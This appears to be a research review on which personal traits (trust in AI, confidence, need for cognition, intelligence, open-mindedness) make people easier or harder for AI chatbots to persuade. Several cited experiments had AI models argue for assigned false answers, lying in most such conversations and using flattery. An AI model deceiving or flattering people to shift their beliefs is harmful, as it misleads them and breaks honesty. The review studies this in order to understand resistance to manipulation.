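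Students also followed one-line recommendations more often when the source had a good track record. Among students who saw the correct answers, 25% followed a recommendation from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Students may therefore have treated the AI's record as a sign of how often it is right, without forming any personal bond with it.

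Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that arguments matter more than deference. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that people believed, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, even though this should have made it seem less neutral. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning substantially weakened the effect. If the arguments cause most of the change in belief, a low opinion of AI may offer little protection to someone who reads them anyway.

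### High reliance from the start

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an unfamiliar AI from the first conversation, and that their reliance fell only when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more as it proved itself.

Their fourth experiment compared human advisers with a newer AI model, GPT-5. The 263 American adults who made the decisions saw the correct answer after each conversation. Their adviser was either the AI or another participant, and the researchers did not say which. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the person's initial answer. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with that answer, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the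 human advisers persuaded 50%.

A good record made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, which would make its past accuracy a better guide to whether it will be right again. Or the human advisers may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining correct answers badly, as when one claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

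These humans were ordinary participants, not experts, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. About half the time, it was not the answer they had chosen themselves. The experiment therefore shows only that people rely on an AI more than on a random stranger. Despite the neutral wording, 94% of the people who talked to the AI correctly identified it afterwards. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

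There is some evidence that reliance can also grow. The AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 83% for AI advisers in general in first conversations, but the rise was not significant. This comparison understates any gain, because the AI argued for the truth in about three quarters of those first conversations and only half of the last ones. With a fairer baseline, the rise was from 74% to 90% and just significant, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

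Five short conversations in one sitting may also be too few for trust to build. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, a month-long study from 2025, people's rate of agreement with an AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week. They could have grown to trust the AI more, or they may have argued less as the task became familiar. Studies that follow the same people for longer, such as *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of conversations, may help show which explanation is right.

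### How sure the person already is

In all four experiments, people who were surer of their answer were less likely to give it up. To see whether this depended on who was right, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and the AI's track record could not distort the comparison. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 18%.

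Confidence mainly protected people whose first answer was correct. Among them, the AI's predicted success rate fell from 82% to 60% as confidence rose from 50% to 90%. Among people whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%, a drop that could be due to chance. Confident people with the right answer perhaps know something about the subject and can use it to find the flaw in a bad argument. Still, the AI was predicted to talk most people out of a correct answer even when they were 90% confident in it.

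This pattern gives the truth an advantage, but a much smaller one when confidence is low. At 50% confidence, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more successful when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. The advantage also depended on the AI holding a conversation. Among students in the third experiment who saw no correct answers, the AI's early conversations persuaded 81% when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. When the AI gave only a one-line recommendation, false answers did no worse than true ones.

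Sometimes the AI exposed a falsehood by conceding, but people can't count on this. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and people had to say on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions whose false answers were hardest to defend.

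Human advisers had more trouble than the AI defending false answers. In the last conversation, the humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer after choosing the correct one themselves. People may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is untrue. An AI may not have that difficulty, but the experiment was too small to show that the truth of an answer affected the AI's success less than the humans'.

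However, holding firm whenever one feels sure is risky, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead many people, so the figure would probably be lower for everyday questions. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were no more resistant than other students, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant.

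Talking to an AI can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with access to the assistant were 11.7 points more confident in their answers than those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Someone who has accepted a false claim from a chatbot may therefore defend it as confidently as they would a true one.

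Confidence also seems to matter for moral questions, which have no objectively correct answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two well-known dilemmas. In one, a person can pull a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants gave their judgment, then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments against it and read those arguments aloud.

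About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, and people with low confidence were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. The study had no control group that judged the dilemmas twice without hearing counterarguments, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The counterarguments came in a recorded video, which can't answer objections, so the study is weak evidence of how people hold up in a live argument.

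Older participants reversed their judgments more often than younger ones (39% against 23% in the switch case and 41% against 32% in the footbridge case), but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Among older participants, those with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse in the footbridge case. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of experience with AI, because 84% of the younger participants had used a system like ChatGPT before, compared with 12% of the older ones.

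### General trust in AI

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with a short questionnaire. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, for example, asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". The evidence is divided on whether people who disagree with such statements are harder for an AI to persuade.

The strongest evidence that people who trust AI more are more likely to follow its wrong answers comes from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which 238 people could consult an AI assistant. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. If a person with average trust followed wrong answers 80% of the time, someone one standard deviation more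 trusting would follow them about 93% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less trusting about 54%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.7.

Tamura and colleagues found that neither trust in AI nor previous experience with systems like ChatGPT predicted who would reverse a moral judgment. Their study had only 130 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of a lesson in how AI models work, also found that trust in AI did not predict how much an AI persuaded people.

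The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the assistant gave an answer with a brief explanation, and people who didn't want to work through the problem had little to judge it by except their opinion of AI. People given the moral dilemmas had a set of arguments to weigh and opinions of their own. General trust may matter most when people want a quick answer, and less when an AI makes a long case that they can assess for themselves. No experiment has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of advice.

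Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the main task, as did Tamura and colleagues, which also weakens the evidence on both sides. Taking an AI's advice several times may lead people to report more trust in AI, so the link that Shaw and Nave found could partly reflect reliance increasing trust. A better test would measure trust before people use the AI, or make the AI seem less trustworthy and see whether people change their answers less.

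### Warmth, personal touches and national origin

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) changed an AI assistant's manner while keeping its arguments the same. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to the assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they answered both questions again.

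Some participants had a warm assistant that used friendly greetings, praise and emojis, while others had a neutral one. In both groups, the assistant used some participants' jobs, studies or hobbies to explain its points. The neutral assistant without these personal references lowered confidence in the experts the most, although the researchers had expected warmth and personal references to make the assistant more persuasive. Adding only one of the two weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about the same.

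Praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or may have made people suspect that it wanted something. The style changes also affected the answers' length and readability, and once the researchers accounted for these, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in their conversations. They did not assign flattery at random, however, and an AI may flatter people who are already starting to agree with it.

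The assistant's style made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it then approved it. Everyone talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show exactly how many of these changes the assistant caused. But someone who was put off by a gushing chatbot, and whose confidence in the experts barely changed, might still have reversed their decision.

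Yazan and colleagues also measured two types of trust after the conversation. Competent trust is the belief that the assistant is capable, and emotional trust is a feeling of comfort in depending on it. Participants moved further towards the assistant's position if they had more competent trust, and less far if they had more emotional trust. These opposite links could cancel out in a questionnaire that adds the two together, which is another possible reason for the mixed findings on general trust. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant less competent, but they were more likely to follow its suggestion.

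An AI's supposed nationality can lower people's trust in it without making them harder to persuade. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced 403 American adults to either "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants rated their trust in the model, then debated it for three rounds on either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The model always argued against the person's initial view.

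Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" model's honesty and good intentions less than the "American" model's, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but thought the two equally capable. Both models then shifted people's views by similar amounts, and the researchers could rule out a difference between the two labels larger than 0.28 standard deviations. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale, though some of that may be drift because there was no control group. People didn't argue back more against the "Chinese" model, and inattention can't explain the result because the analysis included only people who remembered the model's name and country.

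People high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's own nation is exceptional but doesn't get the recognition it deserves, were persuaded less whichever label they saw. Liu and colleagues had expected this trait to matter mainly with the model labeled Chinese, so the general effect needs confirmation. Their findings suggest that labeling an AI's country of origin would do little to protect people from foreign influence. Warning people about bias may work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt the arguments themselves, which a country's name may not do.

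## Need for cognition, reflection, intelligence and expertise

People who think harder may be easier or harder to persuade, depending on the message. They are better at rejecting weak arguments, but a strong argument may move them further than it moves other people, and they are more likely to understand a complicated message. The evidence on AI persuasion is also mixed. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more resistant when an AI argued for an assigned answer to a factual question, but they reported changing their minds more in a month-long Italian study.

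The traits in this section are easy to confuse, but someone can have one without the others. Need for cognition is wanting to think hard, cognitive reflection is checking a first answer, intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, and expertise is knowledge of the subject. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants took a short intelligence test and filled in questionnaires on need for cognition, trust in AI and the desire for definite answers. No two of these measures had a correlation stronger than 0.19.

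### Argument quality and surface cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain why the same message can persuade people for different reasons. "Elaboration" here means thinking about what a message says. People who are willing and able to do this take the "central route", where their response depends mainly on how good the arguments are. People who lack the motivation or ability take the "peripheral route" and rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's looks, a catchy slogan or the number of arguments.

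In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might require a new exam before graduation. Some students heard that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. Students who might have to take the exam themselves responded mainly to the strength of the arguments for it, while the others responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class.

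People high in need for cognition are motivated to think even when nothing personal is at stake. The model therefore implies that they will change their minds more than others when the arguments are strong and less when they are weak. A study that mixes strong and weak arguments might find no overall link between need for cognition and persuasion, even if the trait matters a great deal.

An AI persuader can use both routes at once. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that a chatbot offers reasons and explanations to people who want to examine them, while its fluency, speed and confident tone can persuade people who don't. For example, a message full of statistics might convince a careful reader because the statistics are relevant, and a hurried reader because there are many of them.

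Distrust doesn't necessarily make people think more carefully. Jones and colleagues expected that students who had seen an AI get everything wrong would examine its next argument more closely, which would give true answers a bigger advantage over false ones. In their first experiment, that advantage was instead about 28 points smaller with the AI that had always been wrong than with one that had always been right, and about 37 points smaller than with one that had been right half the time. Students may simply have learned to do the opposite of what the always-wrong AI advised, a shortcut they couldn't use with an AI that was right half the time. Each comparison involved only about 80 students, so this explanation needs a larger test.

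### Understanding a message and accepting it

In 1968, the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model that explains why the most persuadable people might be those in the middle. A message can influence someone only if they take it in, which McGuire called reception, and then accept it, which he called yielding. In its simplest form:

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

P stands for probability, and the second term is the chance that a person yields once they have received the message. Intelligence and similar traits can affect the two terms in opposite ways. A more intelligent person is more likely to understand a difficult argument but also more likely to find its flaws.

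The numbers in the following table are invented. The first three columns describe three people who read a difficult leaflet. The last column shows what would happen if an AI explained the same argument until each person had a 0.95 chance of understanding it, and their readiness to yield stayed the same.

| Person | Reception | Yielding | Influence of the leaflet | Influence with reception at 0.95 |
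|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least reflective | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Moderately reflective | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Most reflective | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The leaflet is most likely to persuade the moderately reflective person. The least reflective person would accept the argument readily but seldom follows it far enough to be persuaded, and the most reflective person understands it but usually rejects it. Once the AI has explained everything, the least reflective person's chance of being persuaded more than triples and becomes the highest of the three, while the most reflective person's chance barely changes. People who were safe from complicated propaganda because they found it confusing or dull would lose that protection.

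This is only arithmetic, and a real AI could change both reception and yielding. It might answer the most reflective person's objections well enough to raise their chance of yielding from 0.3 to 0.6, which would make them as persuadable as the person in the middle. It might also lower reception by writing too much, for example by sending a slow reader 300 words at a time. To test the model, researchers would have to measure understanding separately from acceptance and compare a conversation with a fixed message.

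### Evidence from human persuaders and the news

Rhodes and Wood tested McGuire's ideas in a 1992 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem, as the model predicts when a trait increases reception but reduces yielding. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. This may be because most of the messages were easy to understand, so differences in yielding mattered more than differences in reception. If so, an AI that makes difficult arguments easy to understand might produce the same pattern on a wider range of subjects.

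Research on false news has concentrated on cognitive reflection. In the best-known problem used to measure it, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In 2019, Pennycook and Rand reported that people who did better on such problems were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. This was evidence against the idea that people believe fake news mainly because they use their reasoning to defend their own side.

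A 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues covered 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged news headlines. Better analytical thinkers were better at distinguishing true from false news, and they were also more inclined to call headlines false in general. However, their judgements also depended more on whether a headline suited their politics.

These findings fit *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (Kwek, Peh and colleagues, 2023), a review of 87 articles on the psychology of fake news. It concludes that analytical thinking protects people only when they direct it at whether a claim is true. Someone can think hard about how a story helps their party, or how to word a post that will impress their friends, without asking whether the story is true. People who score high on a reflection test can check an answer, but they may not check a claim they would like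 to believe.

As with other headline studies, these results don't show how well reflective people would hold up against an AI that answers back.

The elaboration likelihood model also implies that careful thinkers should respond less to surface cues, which scammers often use. In *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026) studied this in social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access. They asked 322 British and 329 Gulf Arab participants to imagine that a member of an online group wanted volunteers to try a new app. The app would ask for personal data, and the introduction warned participants that someone might misuse the data.

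Participants then read 12 versions of the request, six with a classic persuasion technique and six without. In one version, for example, about 500 group members had already installed the app, while in its counterpart only about five had. The researchers measured how much each technique increased a person's willingness to take the risk, which separates the technique's effect from their general attitude to risk.

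Need for affect, the tendency to seek out emotional experiences, was strongly linked to how British participants responded when the app's developer seemed likeable. A statistical model that included need for cognition, need for affect and faith in intuition worked best when the developer used reciprocity, the feeling that one should return a favour. That result doesn't show how much need for cognition contributed by itself. The scenarios were also imaginary and fixed, whereas an AI could try a different technique if the first one failed.

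### Resisting an AI that argues for an assigned answer

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that need for cognition helps people resist an AI persuader. In the first three experiments, students filled in the StP-II persuadability questionnaire after arguing with an AI about factual questions. The AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. For example, if it persuaded 70% of students with average need for cognition, it would persuade about 66% of those one standard deviation above average.

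That difference is small compared with the effect of seeing the AI's mistakes. After the researchers corrected for testing the questionnaire's ten subscales, the link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009), but the link with switching answers was just short of significance (p = .054).

The total StP-II score, a measure of general persuadability, also predicted persuasion. Across all three experiments combined, each additional standard deviation was associated with a success rate 3.9 points higher, the same size as the effect of need for cognition. The estimate was in the same direction in each experiment, but the link with switching answers was reliable only in the third and largest.

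Need for cognition accounted for most of the questionnaire's predictive power. People who liked advertising or seldom considered the consequences of their actions were somewhat easier to persuade, but neither result remained statistically significant after the correction. A few questions about whether someone enjoys thinking might therefore predict resistance to AI persuasion about as well as the whole questionnaire, at least for factual questions.

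Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the AI took effort because students had to interpret and respond to fluent arguments packed with information. People who dislike effortful thinking may have been less willing to do this. The messages were not especially hard to follow, though. The researchers limited the AI to about 300 characters per message, and conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. In McGuire's terms, most students probably received the arguments, so any effect of need for cognition would have come mainly through yielding.

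This is evidence that students high in need for cognition were harder to persuade, but not that they were better at telling true answers from false ones. The AI sometimes argued for the correct answer, and although the analysis adjusted for this, it combined both kinds of conversation. These students may therefore have resisted true answers as well as false ones. Students also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and those who had just put little effort into an argument might have been more likely to say they disliked hard thinking.

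### More reported change in Italy

*Talk2AI* was a much longer study, with one conversation a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) and the same AI model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or a Mistral model) throughout. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the participant writing at least 50 words about their own position.

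Before every conversation, participants answered questions about their need for cognition, trust in AI and personality. Afterwards, they used sliders to rate how strongly they still held their original arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the AI had seemed. They also decided how much of an imaginary €100 they would give to a relevant charity.

Carrillo and colleagues analysed these data and found that people higher in need for cognition reported more opinion change, as did people who were more trusting of AI, more agreeable or more extraverted. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, and people who trusted AI more also found the AI more human. A machine-learning model that can pick up complicated patterns and a regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person both supported this general picture.

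Participants' traits and the features of the conversation explained only 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. When the regression also allowed each person their own typical level of change, it explained 55%. Some people consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires mostly did not measure. Part of this difference may reflect how people use a slider rather than how easily they change their minds.

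The measured traits and conversation features were even worse at predicting how people divided the money, explaining less than 6% of the variation. This suggests that feeling influenced is separate from acting differently, although it is weak evidence about real behaviour because the €100 was imaginary.

Participants who began with strong convictions also rarely ended up with weak ones, even if they said that the AI had changed their views. Carrillo and colleagues therefore interpret the opinion-change rating mainly as a measure of how influenced people felt. The title of their study, which says that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people, overstates the evidence. People who scored higher on certain traits reported more change, but the study had no control group and doesn't show that people with low scores can't be persuaded.

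### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies measured persuasion differently, which alone could explain their disagreement. Jones and colleagues compared people's answers before and after each conversation, while *Talk2AI* asked people how much they thought their views had changed. If two people's views on climate policy shift equally, the one who enjoys thinking may report a larger change because they remember more of the arguments or like the idea of having learned something.

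The AI also had a different task in each study. Jones and colleagues told it to persuade students of a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In *Talk2AI*, the AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message and then keep to the subject. It had no assigned position, so a change of opinion might mean that a participant had dropped a bad argument. The website also encouraged participants to challenge the AI by suggesting replies that asked for more detail or questioned its certainty. A thoughtful person might reconsider their views in this kind of conversation without being easy to manipulate.

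Differences in argument quality would fit the elaboration likelihood model. When the AI argued for false answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made false claims in 94% of conversations, so careful students had errors to notice. In *Talk2AI*, an automated classifier found logical fallacies in 14.5% of the AI's messages, slightly less than the 17% it found in people's own. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts conversations with false claims and the second counts messages with faulty reasoning. A proper test would randomly give people strong or weak arguments for the same position. If the model is right, people with a higher need for cognition should be persuaded more by the strong arguments and less by the weak ones.

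The subject may matter too. Someone willing to work through a physics or probability question can sometimes find the right answer without outside help. Discussions of vaccines or climate change depend much more on facts that people can't check by thinking, so those who enjoy effortful thought might take in more of the AI's evidence. However, the two studies differed in too many other ways to show whether the subject made the difference.

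The participants also differed. Jones and colleagues studied American psychology students with an average age of about 21, while *Talk2AI* recruited Italian adults aged 18 to 69. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI* were included in the final data, partly because many didn't finish all four conversations. People who dislike thinking hard may have been more likely to drop out, especially if they also found the AI unconvincing. Losing them would distort the measured link between need for cognition and opinion change, though it is hard to know by how much.

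Finally, the analyses treated need for cognition differently. Jones and colleagues used a single subscale, while Carrillo and colleagues split the trait into the desire to take on difficult problems and the persistence to finish them. Carrillo and colleagues also started with 58 possible predictors and used an algorithm to choose among them. The estimate for one trait can depend on which others are in the analysis, particularly if the traits overlap.

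The differences in measurement and in the AI's instructions seem to matter most. Need for cognition may give people some protection against an AI that pushes a fixed answer, and may also make them more willing to say that a critical conversation changed their views. Neither result shows that thoughtful people are generally safe from AI persuasion or vulnerable to it.

### Accepting an assistant's wrong answer

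Need for cognition may also affect whether people consult an AI at all. Shaw and Nave studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person gives a tool part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

In the first experiment, people solved problems from a version of the cognitive reflection test. Those without an assistant solved 46% of them. Those who could consult an assistant solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer, but only 32% when it was set to give the tempting wrong one. The last two figures include problems on which people chose not to consult it.

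It is harder to establish whether people really surrendered, because the researchers could see who adopted a wrong answer but not how much they had thought about it first. Someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the answer without reading further.

Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition raised people's odds of solving a problem when the assistant was wrong by 86% and lowered their odds of opening the chat by 35%. Among people who did consult the assistant, need for cognition didn't reliably reduce how often they followed it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either considerable protection or none. People who enjoyed thinking seem to have protected themselves at least partly by working on problems alone.

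Working alone is a disadvantage when the assistant is reliable. In the second experiment, people with no time limit who used the assistant at least twice solved 80% of the problems when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those who used it once or never solved about 52%. The assistant was wrong half the time, so the two groups did about equally well overall. If it had nearly always been right, people who avoided it would have done much worse than those who used it.

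Intelligence gave stronger protection in the first experiment. The researchers estimated that if someone of average intelligence followed the assistant's wrong answers 80% of the time, someone one standard deviation higher would follow them about 48% of the time. More intelligent people may simply have been better at solving the problems, so they could more easily see that the assistant was wrong.

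The second experiment found no link between intelligence and following the assistant. But that analysis combined correct and incorrect advice, and a capable person should follow the correct advice and reject the rest, so the two tendencies could cancel out. Across all three experiments, people lower in intelligence and need for cognition were more vulnerable to wrong answers.

The need for closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty, is also relevant. In the first experiment, each standard deviation increase in this trait roughly doubled the odds that someone who consulted the assistant would adopt its answer. The evidence was fairly weak (p = .036), and the trait had no clear effect on accuracy or on how often people consulted the assistant.

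Shaw and Nave also tested the effects of time pressure and of feedback combined with payment. When people worked without an assistant, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered their accuracy from 47% to 33%. The limit didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because they already did so about three quarters of the time. In the third experiment, people who received feedback and 20 cents for each correct answer rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received neither. Feedback and payment also made people slightly more likely to follow correct advice (92% compared with 88%).

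The financial incentives and feedback therefore improved discernment instead of just making people suspicious. This result fits the elaboration likelihood model, since people who have something to gain should examine an answer more carefully. But the experiment combined incentives with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

### Expertise

Jones and colleagues asked students to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability, and found that these ratings didn't predict resistance to the AI, even though someone who knows a subject well should find it easier to spot a false claim about it. Students who rated themselves higher had been slightly more accurate and more confident before the conversations, so the ratings weren't meaningless.

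In probability, students who rated themselves higher were somewhat easier to persuade (p = .036). This could be chance, since the researchers tested three topics and found no link in the other two or in all three combined. Alternatively, people who have studied some probability may know that its correct answers are often surprising, which could make a surprising wrong answer easier to believe.

Jones and colleagues conclude that being willing to think carefully about an argument may be more useful than expertise. Their evidence supports this for students with modest knowledge, but it is weak for real experts because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". A physicist who has taught the relevant topic for years might be much harder to fool than a student who has taken one course.

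Self-rated expertise also mixes knowledge with self-confidence. Kwek and colleagues describe research by Pennycook and Rand in which people who claimed to know more than they did were more likely to believe fake news. If some students overrated themselves, their vulnerability could have hidden the benefit of real knowledge in others. To separate the two, researchers would need to test people's knowledge before an AI argues with them, and include specialists as well as beginners.

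## Open-mindedness, agreeableness and other personality traits

Open-mindedness includes a willingness to change one's mind, which people who can think hard don't necessarily have. It could make a person either harder or easier to persuade. Open-minded people look for evidence on both sides, which should help them reject false claims, but they also change their minds when someone gives them a reason that is good or seems good.

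Suppose a chatbot tells two women that a safe vaccine is dangerous. Anna refuses to consider the claim and keeps a true belief for a bad reason. Beth takes the claim seriously. If she reads independent studies, she will probably find that it is false, but if she only asks the chatbot for more evidence, her open-mindedness helps the chatbot mislead her.

In surveys, open-minded people are less likely to believe conspiracy theories. There is little evidence on whether they also resist AI persuaders, and findings on broader traits such as agreeableness are inconsistent.

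### Four related traits

Psychologists measure open-mindedness and its opposites with several questionnaires, which overlap but ask about different things.

| Trait | Meaning | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | Willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise it | Should people take account of evidence that goes against their beliefs? |
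| Intellectual humility | Recognising that one's own beliefs could be wrong | Do you accept that some of your opinions may be mistaken? |
| Dogmatism | Certainty that no evidence could shake | Could anything make you doubt your most important beliefs? |
| Need for closure | Wanting a definite answer and disliking uncertainty | Do uncertain situations bother you? |

A person can be humble without being actively open-minded. For example, someone might admit that they could be wrong about immigration but never read anything by the other side.

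Need for closure, the desire to have a question settled, can lead people to defend an answer they already have or to accept one they are offered. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found in 1993 that people with a strong need for closure resisted persuasion when they already had information to base an opinion on, but were easier to persuade when they had none. This may be why people high in need for closure more often adopted the assistant's answer in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, since some of them probably hadn't worked out an answer of their own.

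### Open-mindedness and conspiracy theories

In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) asked 1,692 people eight questions about whether beliefs or opinions should change with the evidence. People who agreed more strongly that beliefs should change were more sceptical of conspiracy theories, and the link was stronger among Democrats than Republicans. In *Open-mindedness predicts support for public health measures and disbelief in conspiracy theories*, Pärnamets, Alfano and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in survey answers from 46,745 people in 68 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. More open-minded people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories about the pandemic and more likely to support public health measures.

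Education could explain both results if it encourages both open-mindedness and disbelief in conspiracy theories. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* notes that many of the conspiracy theories in this research are false. Open-minded people may therefore be better at avoiding false beliefs in general, without being especially resistant to conspiracy theories.

A survey that asks only about false theories also can't separate discernment from a general habit of disbelief.

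### Teaching people to think open-mindedly

Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues tested whether a text of about 300 words could encourage open-minded thinking. Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, describes their two experiments and reproduces the text. It began with a social norm: in a survey, 80% of people had agreed that they should look for more information on both sides before making up their minds. It then warned that some people who produce online content exploit readers' confidence in their existing opinions, and listed five mistakes:

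- being overconfident
- not considering alternatives
- feeling that one understands a position until someone asks for an explanation
- looking only for supporting evidence
- treating all evidence as support, even when it isn't

The text also told readers to ask whether a source explained how it had avoided these mistakes, rather than be sceptical of everything.

The researchers recruited 462 Americans through Reddit for the first experiment and 464 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, for the second. They randomly chose who read the text. The control group did nothing instead in the first experiment and sorted words in the second. Everyone then answered questions about their thinking style and belief in conspiracy theories, and judged a mix of real and fake headlines.

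People who read the text scored higher on actively open-minded thinking in both experiments and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. In the first experiment, they were also less willing to share fake news and less likely to believe several types of conspiracy theory, especially those about global manipulation or hidden evidence of aliens. The reduction in conspiracy belief was smaller in the second experiment.

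The higher open-mindedness scores are the least convincing of these results. Participants had just read that open-minded thinking was good and that most people approved of it, so some may have repeated this in the questionnaire without thinking any differently. The headline results are harder to explain this way, because the text contained nothing about which headlines were real.

Scores on cognitive reflection problems also rose, so the text may have worked by making people check their first answers. Biddlestone's team doubt this because people with higher reflection scores were not consistently better at judging headlines or less inclined to believe conspiracy theories, and in some analyses were more inclined to believe them. Higher scores on actively open-minded thinking were associated with better results in both experiments, and intellectual humility and tolerance of uncertainty didn't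 fully explain this association.

A separate experiment supports the idea that reflection isn't enough. *Can Reflection Mitigate Covid-19 Vaccine Conspiracy Beliefs and Hesitancy* tested whether an established reflection exercise affected conspiracy beliefs and support for vaccination among 1,483 people, including some who were for vaccines, some neutral and some hesitant. The exercise did not have the predicted effects. It did increase support for vaccination among people high in intellectual humility, but this finding needs confirmation because the main predictions failed.

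Biddlestone's argument about why the text worked rests partly on correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the text but not the thinking style, so something else the text changed, such as how carefully people read the headlines, could have raised both scores. Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá (2026), in *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction*, write that causal evidence for the role of open-minded thinking is still lacking, and propose experiments to look for it.

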